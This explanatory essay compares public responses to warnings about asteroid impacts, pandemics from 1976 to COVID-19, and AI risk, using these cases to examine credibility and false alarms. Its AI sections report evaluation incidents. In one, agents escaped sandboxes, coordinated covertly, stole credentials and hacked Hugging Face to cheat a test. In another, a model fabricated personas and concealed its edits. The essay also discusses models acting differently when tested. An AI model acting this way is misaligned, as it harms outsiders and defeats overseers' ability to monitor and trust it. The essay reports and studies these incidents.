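Astronomers used their procedures for announcing a danger after a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. The asteroid was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. In late January 2025 its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, the agreed threshold for a public notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies. The asteroid reached 3 on the Torino scale. The estimated chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell almost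 to zero within a week.

It is normal for the estimated chance of an impact to rise and then suddenly fall, although this can look as though the astronomers panicked and then changed their minds. Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to cross the Earth's orbit at any point along a line 1.3 million kilometres long. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so if it lies on that line, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%, although the asteroid's path has not changed. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero. Astronomers explained this while the estimate was still rising. Many people joked about the asteroid online, but the space agencies kept publishing the odds and had nothing to retract when the danger passed.

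The search for smaller asteroids is still far behind the schedule Congress set. By 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth objects more than 140 metres wide. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images that June, should find many more. NASA is also building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat, including those closer to the Sun, where the Chelyabinsk object came from. It will cost more than a billion dollars, over twenty times the capital cost of the plan NASA declined in 1993. The White House kept NEO Surveyor in its 2025 proposal to cut NASA's science budget by almost half.

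## Was pandemic preparedness ridiculed, and what earned it support?

People have laughed at warnings about pandemics much less than at warnings about asteroids. Nearly everyone has had flu, and the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people, so another one never sounded like science fiction. Instead, politicians neglected the work of public health experts between outbreaks, often while agreeing that it was important. When a feared pandemic turned out to be mild or never came, people were angry with the experts for frightening them and wasting their money. There were jokes too, but mostly after something had gone wrong.

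### The pandemic that never came

In February 1976 the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified an unfamiliar flu virus in samples from army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests showed it had spread among more than 200 recruits. David Sencer, the CDC's director, proposed vaccinating the whole country. He wanted a decision within two weeks because manufacturers, who grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the year's production. If they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not start again for months.

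Politicians took the warning seriously. All four congressional committees that considered the plan backed it, and President Ford announced it alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines. The programme had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), but the expected pandemic never came.

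In November, doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Investigators eventually counted 532 cases. Early figures suggested that about 1 in 105,000 vaccinated people developed the syndrome and 1 in 2 million died of it. During a pandemic that would have been a small risk to accept, but there was no swine flu for the vaccine to prevent, and the government stopped the programme on 16 December.

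The press had become hostile before that. On 11 October, three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. News agencies started a national count of such deaths, although 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died each day. Ford then had his own shot on television to reassure people. Two days later, on *Saturday Night Live*, Chevy Chase played him in a debate with a syringe sticking out of his arm. *Season 2, Episode 4* (Morris, 2020) also describes a joke that Spain had requested swine flu vaccine for its late dictator, General Franco.

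The syringe joke in the sketch was more about Ford than about fear of flu. In a Gallup poll published at the end of August, before the sketch and the deaths in Pittsburgh, only 53% of Americans intended to get a shot, so comedians did not start the public's doubts. The harshest label, "Swine Flu Fiasco", was the title of an opinion article that the *New York Times* ran after the vaccination programme had stopped.

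Joseph Califano, the next health secretary, replaced Sencer and commissioned a review from the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the public health expert Harvey Fineberg. In *Reflections*, the review's concluding chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) judged that "in the absence of manifest danger, all-out action was a mistake". Sencer had combined two decisions with different deadlines. The government had to order the vaccine quickly, but it could have waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone. Leading sceptics in the states told the reviewers they could have vaccinated people within two months of such an outbreak.

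Neustadt and Fineberg also criticised the experts for refusing to estimate how likely a pandemic was. When Ford asked in July whether anything had changed since March, his advisers said that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. They could have lowered an estimate of 10% as the months passed without a case, but they had given no estimate, so Ford had no reason to reconsider.

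The reviewers feared for the CDC's reputation, because reporters had considered it almost the last federal agency above suspicion. They expected people to accuse it of crying wolf when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* blames the episode for a lasting backlash against flu vaccination. If so, other influences eventually outweighed it, since the share of older Americans who got an annual flu shot roughly doubled in the 1990s, to about two-thirds.

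Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still defended the decision, arguing that officials should overreact rather than underreact when lives are at stake. That is a good argument for making the vaccine, but a weaker one for giving it to tens of millions of healthy people when the virus had spread only on one army base.

### A president reads about 1918

By late 2005, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about half of the roughly 120 people known to have caught it since 2003. It rarely passed from person to person, but scientists feared it could evolve to do so easily. That summer, President George W. Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. According to Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005*, he gave the book to Fran Townsend, his homeland security adviser, and told her the country needed a strategy. She remembers thinking "What?" at a time when she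 was busy with terrorism, hurricanes and wildfires.

Other officials also had doubts, but they changed their minds within months. Tom Bossert, who worked in Bush's White House, thinks this was because most of them had been in government during the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. After that, he says, it was "no longer fantastical" to plan for unlikely disasters.

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans at the end of August, and people blamed Bush for the government's slow response. Time's *Bush v Bird Flu* describes him at a press conference in September, eager to show how much he had studied pandemics and recommending Barry's book. He had read the book before Katrina, so his interest predated the storm, but the storm gave him and Congress a strong reason not to look unprepared again.

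In *Remarks on the National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response*, Bush (2005) presented his pandemic flu plan to scientists at the National Institutes of Health on 1 November. He asked for $7.1 billion, including $5 billion for vaccines and drugs, according to *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic* (2005) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. His opponents complained that the plan was late and too small. At a U.S. Senate hearing, the Democrat Tom Harkin praised it but called it "long overdue". TerraDaily's *Bush Unveils US Flu Readiness Plan* quotes another Democratic senator, Chuck Schumer, who objected that the plan would cover only 7% of the population.

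Congress provided most of the money, and cabinet members rehearsed their responses in exercises. People could support this without believing that H5N1 in particular would cause a pandemic, because the twentieth century had seen three flu pandemics and the same factories and stockpiles would help against the next one, whatever the strain.

### "Little porky things"

Support faded when H5N1 did not spread between people. In 2007 Congress included $650 million for pandemic flu in a spending bill, but Bush vetoed it because it also required troops to withdraw from Iraq. CIDRAP's *Congress cut pandemic funds before passing spending bill* (2007) reports that the flu money was cut in the negotiations that followed. Congress had still not approved the last instalment of Bush's 2005 request, about $870 million, when President Obama took office in January 2009. Democrats tried to include it in his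 economic stimulus bill.

The bill needed a few Republican votes in the Senate, including that of Susan Collins of Maine. She said that flu preparedness was worthwhile but would not boost the economy and belonged in the ordinary budget. Roll Call's *Sen. Collins Defends Role in Axing Pandemic Flu Funds* (2009) notes that two months earlier she had asked for $905 million more for health emergencies, so she was not ridiculing the danger.

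Schumer came closer to ridicule, though he had once criticised Bush's plan as inadequate. To win over Republicans, he assured reporters that "all those little porky things" from the House's version were gone. Pork is slang for wasteful spending that politicians add to please their supporters. CIDRAP's *Stimulus bill headed for passage minus pandemic funds* (2009) reports that negotiators kept only $50 million of the House's $900 million, which was for the health department's computer security. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Swine flu as pork* (2009), the cut caused little controversy at the time.

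Ten weeks later a new swine flu virus, H1N1, was spreading in Mexico and the United States. Roll Call's *Hill in a Fever Over Swine Flu* (2009) describes members of Congress rushing to find money again. Collins's spokesman said there was no evidence that a lack of funds had hampered the response. He was probably right, since money approved in February could not have produced a vaccine by April. In June Congress approved $7.65 billion for pandemic flu, almost nine times as much as it had cut.

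### The "fake pandemic"

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a flu pandemic on 11 June 2009, and governments ordered vaccine for much of their populations. The disease turned out to be milder than they had feared. By April 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,000 deaths. CDC (2012) later reported an estimate of 151,700 to 575,400 deaths in the first year, most of them never confirmed by a test. That is similar to the toll of an ordinary flu season, except that most of the dead were under 65.

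By January 2010 many countries had far more vaccine than they could use. CIDRAP's *Health officials, experts reject 'false pandemic' charges* attributes the surplus to falling cases and to people needing only one dose each. France cancelled 50 million of the 94 million doses it had ordered.

In December 2009, Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, proposed an investigation by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member countries. In *Faked Pandemics*, Wodarg, Aburto Baselga and colleagues (2009) accused drug companies of influencing scientists and health agencies to alarm governments so that the companies could sell more flu vaccines and drugs. They made the same accusation about the bird flu campaign of 2005 and 2006. WHO called any suggestion that the pandemic was fake "wrong and irresponsible", according to Intellectual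 Property Watch's *WHO Lashes Out As Council Of Europe Preps Hearing On Flu Pandemic* (2010).

The assembly's inquiry made a more careful accusation. Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, did not conclude that anyone had invented the pandemic. Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, argued that WHO had "vastly overrated" its seriousness and that governments had wasted large sums as a result. He also objected to WHO's secrecy:

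- WHO refused to name the members of the emergency committee that advised it, so outsiders could not check whether they had links to drug companies.
- In May 2009 it had changed how it described its alert levels. Some experts said this let it declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was severe, though WHO denied changing the definition.
- Several European countries had signed contracts to buy vaccine that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic, so the wording was worth a lot of money.

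In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* reported that flu drug makers had paid some of the experts who helped write WHO's earlier guidance. The full Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe endorsed Flynn's conclusions on 24 June, according to its press office (PACE, 2010).

WHO had meanwhile appointed a committee of outside experts to review its response. Harvey Fineberg, who had helped write the verdict on 1976, chaired it. WHO staff supported its work, but the committee held its main sessions in public and questioned critics, including Flynn. CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* reports that the committee found "no evidence of malfeasance" but criticised WHO for failing to explain how severe the disease was or what it meant by a pandemic. According to The Hindu, an important part of the committee's explanation was that the virus looked severe when it first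 struck Mexico City, and nobody could tell how mild it was until late summer. Governments had to order vaccine before then.

In WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), Fineberg wrote, "We were lucky this time". Flynn took the same mild outcome as evidence of waste. Which of them was right depends on how likely a severe pandemic seemed when governments placed their orders. The outcome can't settle the question, because sensible and foolish precautions both look unnecessary when the disaster doesn't happen. Astronomers could clear up a false alarm within days by recalculating an orbit, but virologists have no similar way to show what a virus might have done.

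### Did COVID-19 vindicate the people who had warned?

Governments had plenty of warning before COVID-19. In 2019 the American health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. It showed that officials did not know who was in charge and that hospitals would run short of equipment. That September the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group set up by WHO and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

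Some people mocked early concern about the new virus. In February 2020 the technology site Recode reported as a curiosity that Silicon Valley investors had stopped shaking hands. At a rally that month, President Trump called Democrats' criticism of his response to the virus "their new hoax". But the CDC's faulty first test kits also slowed the American response, and within weeks so many people had died that the jokes no longer mattered.

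WHO estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. The pandemic confirmed the warnings, but it did not make the people who gave them more popular. Bill Gates had said in a widely watched 2015 talk that the world was not ready for the next epidemic. In a May 2020 YouGov poll, 44% of Republicans believed that he wanted to use vaccines to implant microchips in people. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had helped run an exercise about an imaginary coronavirus in October 2019, and conspiracy theorists took this as proof that the researchers had planned the real pandemic.

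Trust in scientists in general also fell. The Pew Research Center found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in them in April 2020, compared with 73% in autumn 2023. The fall was much larger among Republicans. Before the pandemic, scientists asked for laboratories and stockpiles, which few people opposed. During the pandemic, the public associated scientists with school closures, masks and compulsory vaccination. People could accept that scientists had been right about the danger and still think these measures did too much harm.

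Experts also made mistakes, and even those who correctly predict a disaster may misjudge who will cope with it. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, produced by Johns Hopkins and other institutions, ranked the United States as the best prepared of 195 countries. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19.

### Support after the emergency

In 2022 President Biden asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress provided very little of it. Congress did create a permanent White House office for pandemic policy that December, but by mid-2025, in Trump's second term, the office had no staff.

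Other American decisions went beyond neglect. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO, citing its handling of COVID-19, and the order took effect in January 2026. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would shrink from 82,000 employees to 62,000. It then ended funding for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The same technology had produced COVID-19 vaccines in under a year. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections. Congress resisted some of the cuts, keeping the CDC's 2026 budget roughly level when the administration wanted to halve it.

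The pandemic led WHO's members to adopt a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. A committee had approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Participating manufacturers will give WHO quick access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. In return, they get access to samples and genetic data from dangerous viruses. The agreement states that WHO cannot order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination, powers that many opponents had feared it would gain.

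The terms of that exchange were so contentious that the members left them to an annex due by May 2026. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 of them have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States, which has some of the world's most important vaccine makers, took no part in the final negotiations, so the agreement will not bind it.

### The cycle of panic and neglect

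The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board complained in 2019 of a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends. This can happen even if every politician believes the warnings. Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic is 2% a year. The chance of at least one in a four-year presidential term is

1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup> ≈ 8%,

so a president who pays for preparation will probably leave office with nothing to show for it. Over 50 years, the chance is about 64%.

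Voters make the problem worse. In a 2009 study, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, even though, by the researchers' estimate, a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

Governments also tend to pay for preparedness with one-off emergency money, which runs out. The American national stockpile handed out about 85 million protective masks in 2009 and had not replaced most of them when hospitals ran short in 2020. Fineberg's committee had recommended a fund that WHO could draw on in emergencies. In 2014 he said he knew of no steps towards creating one, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*. WHO's members approved a fund the following year, after Ebola had killed more than 11,000 people, mostly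 in West Africa.

A disaster can end the neglect for a while, but it also gives people reasons to move on. They may think that a once-in-a-century event won't happen again soon. Governments are in debt from the response, and politicians would rather argue about who handled it badly than pay to prepare for the next one. Bossert thinks lasting preparation needs experienced leaders, a budget every year, and institutions that survive a change of president.

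Military and security agencies can provide some of that continuity. The US Army helped develop the first flu vaccines in the 1940s, and a navy laboratory in San Diego helped find the first American cases of swine flu in 2009. But these sponsors have their own priorities. For much of the 2010s, anthrax vaccine took up nearly half of the national stockpile's budget because officials feared a biological attack.

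Exercises are useful mainly when somebody acts on the results. Bush's cabinet rehearsed a plan it was already paying for, and officials built on parts of that plan in 2020. The Crimson Contagion exercise identified shortages only months before COVID-19, and the government did not fix them in time.

The most durable support has gone to work that is useful every year. WHO has coordinated a worldwide network of flu laboratories since 1952. The ordinary flu vaccine needs regular updates, which gives governments a reason to keep the laboratories open between pandemics, and the same laboratories can spot a new strain. Nigeria benefited from a similar arrangement in July 2014, when a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities. Staff from the country's polio programme already knew how to trace contacts and run an emergency centre, and they helped end the outbreak after 20 cases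 and 8 deaths. Donors had funded that programme to get rid of polio, and it would have been worth the money without the Ebola outbreak.

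## Which of these routes to credibility are open to AI risk?

Asteroid researchers could point to craters, and later to a comet hitting Jupiter, when they asked for a few telescopes. Public health experts could point to the 1918 flu pandemic when they asked for laboratories that would be useful every year, even without a pandemic. People who warn about AI have some of the same advantages, but gained several of them only in 2026.

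| Factor | Asteroids | Pandemics | AI risk in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | Craters and asteroids that anyone can count | Past pandemics and samples of viruses | Records of models breaking rules, but no catastrophe |
| A visible event | Shoemaker-Levy 9, then Chelyabinsk | COVID-19 | Break-ins at real companies, with no deaths |
| An agreed probability | Yes, roughly | Roughly, from a few past cases | No |
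| A cheap first request | Telescopes for $50 million | Flu laboratories | Tracking and investigating incidents |
| Trusted official bodies | NASA and the International Astronomical Union | WHO and national agencies, which lost trust during COVID-19 | Several, all new and dependent on companies for access |
| Careful handling of false alarms | The Torino scale and checks before announcements | Weak in 1976 and 2009 | No agreed scale or procedure |

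### Break-ins during tests

The most striking evidence about AI comes from cybersecurity tests, in which developers measure how well a model can break into computers. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, a model has to exploit a flaw in a program to find a hidden piece of text. Each agent (a copy of the model) worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access.

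OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found they could leave notes for each other in a shared system for installing software, and then got out by making that system contact the internet for them. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board in one week. Some of them looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They used passwords that Hugging Face customers had accidentally exposed, found two previously unknown flaws, and ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

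The agents did all this to cheat on a test. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most agents already had the hidden text, but they had read online that the scoring program also checked how they found it, so they kept hacking for days. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, and the hacking did not improve their scores.

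Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access because these might be useful to the group, which fits the theory of instrumental goals. The incident also weakens Philip Ball's point that operators could have switched the system off if they had been paying attention. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the message board activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July did not know what it meant. However, this was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because OpenAI could still stop the tests and began doing so on the day its monitoring raised the alarm.

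Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents. The test instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In the worst incident, Mythos 5, a successor to the model that had alarmed the White House in May, uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database.

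Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that view in September after an experiment in which its researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the target was real. The model usually attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this reckless, but found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

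Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did see a model hide what it had done. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of these. In one run, the model invented several people to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

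AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, switched off the developers' safety filters and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise. These conditions make the behaviour less surprising, but nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this sort of thing "genie behavior", which is close to what Bostrom meant by the paperclip example.

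The incidents show that models will sometimes deceive and harm outsiders to finish a task, but not that a model would fight its operators for control or that it could win. They were also much less vivid public events than Shoemaker-Levy 9. Still, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face break-in prompted new calls for curbs on AI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the break-in a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

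### What official bodies have found

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It concluded in February that AI systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control. Agents failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they could not pass identity checks.

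The report's evidence stops before December 2025, and some of it is already out of date. OpenAI's agents kept up their attack for days, and each run in Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 also got past an obstacle similar to an identity check. It needed a phone number to register an email address and couldn't get the money for one, so it used a free disposable email service. That falls far short of surviving an attempt to shut it down, and the report's main conclusion may well still be right.

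*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, supports that conclusion. It distinguishes evidence that AI systems have particular capabilities they would need to escape control from evidence that they could combine them all. But it cites the *International AI Safety Report* for its view that current capabilities are insufficient, so it isn't independent support.

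The United Nations has set up its own panel of 40 scientists. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that science cannot guarantee that agents will follow instructions. A system without such a guarantee may still be safe. At the report's launch on 1 July, before the Hugging Face break-in, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News (2026)). Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members were senior advisers to that report, so agreement between the two groups counts for less than it would if they were separate.

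Government institutes add repeated tests of many models. AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems since 2023 (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). In one set of tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat (The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In Anthropic's own tests, by contrast, newer models took a severely harmful action less often, in about 30% of trials compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

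These are fairly good measurements of behaviour in a test, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Astronomers don't have this problem, because observing an asteroid doesn't change its course.

### Why nobody agrees on a probability

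Astronomers can count craters and asteroids, and their numbers change with size in a fairly regular way. The impact rate also hardly changes from one century to the next.

AI incidents can be counted too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). But calculating how often incidents happen also requires a total to compare them with. AISI saw unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found seven runs with serious break-ins, or about one per 70 million records. Neither rate applies to AI in general, because most of Anthropic's records came from situations where a break-in was impossible or pointless, while the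 conditions in AISI's exercise strongly favoured one.

Even a good figure for small incidents would not give the probability of a catastrophe. A large asteroid obeys the same physics as a small one, but an AI that could defeat every attempt to stop it would have to be much more capable than today's models. Experts disagree about whether anyone will build one. The *International AI Safety Report* says expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly", from people who find it implausible to people who think it could end in extinction. Averaging their guesses hides the disagreement without resolving it.

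*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a research report on preparing for loss of control of AI, declines to estimate how likely it is. It notes that the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed that the US Department of Energy assess the likelihood. An official estimate would still rest mostly on judgement, but it could be useful because it would give experts something to revise, which they lacked in the swine flu programme of 1976.

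### A cheap first request

METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models involved and their training data. Like the asteroid search, this would cost little compared with what it might reveal, and it makes sense even to people who think extinction is impossible, because any company whose servers have been broken into wants to know why. California has made a start with SB 53, which requires developers to report incidents that involve a loss of control.

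The asteroid search dealt with most of the problem by itself, because it showed that no known large asteroid would hit the Earth in the next century. If it had found one on course, governments would probably have had decades to respond. A register of AI incidents can't give similar reassurance about a system that doesn't exist yet. People who expect AI to improve very quickly also fear there will be little time between a clear warning and a disaster, so they want governments to slow development now, which would be expensive.

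Investigators also need the companies' cooperation. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI could remove information from their report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy criticised these terms. They wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US board that investigates plane crashes, imposed by law if companies would not agree.

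### An industry that makes the hazard

Asteroids are a natural hazard, so no company loses money when governments look for them, and aerospace firms and observatories gain contracts. Drug companies likewise profit when governments prepare for pandemics. But a slowdown in AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal of money, and they can pay for lobbyists and election campaigns to prevent it.

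The ozone layer is a closer comparison in this respect. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs. The largest manufacturer, DuPont, said the following year that it would stop making them. This shows that an industry's opposition can be overcome, but in this case scientists could measure the hole and DuPont was developing substitutes to sell, whereas AI companies have no substitute for a more capable model.

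AI companies also face distrust like that Edward Teller met at Los Alamos, because critics suspect them of using frightening stories as advertising. The Hugging Face case is hard to explain as advertising, because the company announced the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. GitHub, the website where Mythos 5 tried to plant its code, also confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

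Astronomers dealt with Teller by keeping the search for asteroids separate from his bombs. AI safety researchers can try something similar by having people who don't sell AI measure the danger. Independent measurement is harder for them than it was for astronomers, who owned their telescopes. AISI, for example, needed developers to let it switch off their safety filters. OpenAI expects that models anyone can download will soon be about as capable as the ones it tested. Outsiders could then repeat many of these experiments without permission, but criminals could use the same models.

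### Crying wolf

In December 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending. Few of the best-known warnings had said that it would end by then. The 2023 statement on extinction gave no date, and Geoffrey Hinton said that year that AI might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043. But some early proposals for strict regulation covered models no more powerful than ones people were already using without disaster, and it is easy to misremember such precautions as predictions.

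The worry will become more serious if 2030 passes quietly, since some people now talk about extinction by the end of the decade. How much a quiet decade should count against them depends on what they said. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 90%, and nothing happens. The first thought this outcome 90% likely and the second thought it 10% likely, so the evidence favours the first by

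0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 to 1.

The first forecaster loses very little compared with a third who thought catastrophe impossible, since the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened is only 1 to 0.9. The public may be less careful and lump all three together as people who were wrong or right about AI. The field would then lose standing just as more capable systems increased the danger.

Astronomers limited this problem with the Torino scale and with rules about checking a calculation before announcing it. AI researchers have no equivalent, and they could not copy the Torino scale exactly, because it needs a probability that everyone can calculate. But they could agree on how to describe incidents, including whether a model left its test environment, harmed outsiders, hid its actions or resisted being stopped. On such a scale, AISI's incident would count as deception of outsiders but not as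 an escape. Anthropic's experience suggests that reassuring claims need as much checking as alarming ones. It published an explanation that was too comforting and corrected it publicly within about six weeks.

### The warnings that people forget

Comparing AI risk with asteroids and pandemics is a bit unfair to sceptics, because both of those warnings turned out to have some merit. The comparison is subject to survivorship bias, since people remember experts who were laughed at and then proved right, and mostly forget those who were laughed at and wrong.

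Suppose people mock 100 strange warnings, of which 10 are sound. Nine of the sound ones become famous. Of the 90 unsound ones, 85 are forgotten and 5 become famous as mistakes. Someone who looks only at the famous cases sees 9 sound warnings out of 14, or 64%, when the true share is 10%. Ridicule is therefore no evidence that a warning is sound, and the same applies to ridiculed scientific claims such as cold fusion.

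Some warnings are hard to classify even afterwards. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Programmers say their repairs prevented failures. The economist John Quiggin and others have argued that the danger was exaggerated, because countries and small businesses that did much less repair work also had few failures.

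Both explanations are partly right. The bug was real, and a hospital computer in Sheffield that nobody had repaired properly miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, giving more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Places that did little to prepare also benefited from software that others had repaired, but they would have suffered more if predictions of failing power grids and falling aeroplanes had been accurate. The year 2000 bug is a poor guide to AI because programmers knew exactly what was wrong, how to fix it and when they had to finish.

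Fears of self-replicating nanotechnology are a better example for sceptics. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If they escaped, they might consume every living thing, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy repeated the warning in *Wired* in 2000. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, replied that such machines could not work, because the "fingers" they would need to move single atoms would also be made of atoms, and would be too fat and too sticky. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society saw no sign that anyone would build such machines in the foreseeable future and recommended research on whether ordinary nanoparticles are toxic.

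Nobody has built the machines Drexler described, and he has said he wishes he had never used the phrase "grey goo". He and a colleague argued in 2004 that useful molecular factories would not need to copy themselves. As with early AI risk, a few people reasoned about a technology that did not exist, and the most frightening version drew attention away from everything else. The important difference is that nanotechnology research never moved towards Drexler's machines, whereas AI systems have steadily gained abilities that sceptics thought were far away.

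### Should advocates say that they fear extinction?

People who worry about AI disagree about how to use these lessons. Some build credibility with modest claims, for example about cyberattacks or transparency, and say little about extinction. Nate Soares thinks this is a mistake. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In MIRI's 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argued that listeners notice embarrassment, so advocates who act as if their fear is shameful teach others to treat it that way.

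Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it might begin within three years.

His main example is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Soares had advised the people writing it to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. After the veto, one of them concluded instead that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares replied that national politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance hadn't heard the warning about extinction, because they talked about AI regulation as if it concerned an ordinary young industry. He also thinks that people notice when a request doesn't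 fit the fear behind it, such as when someone who believes everyone is going to die asks for annual reports.

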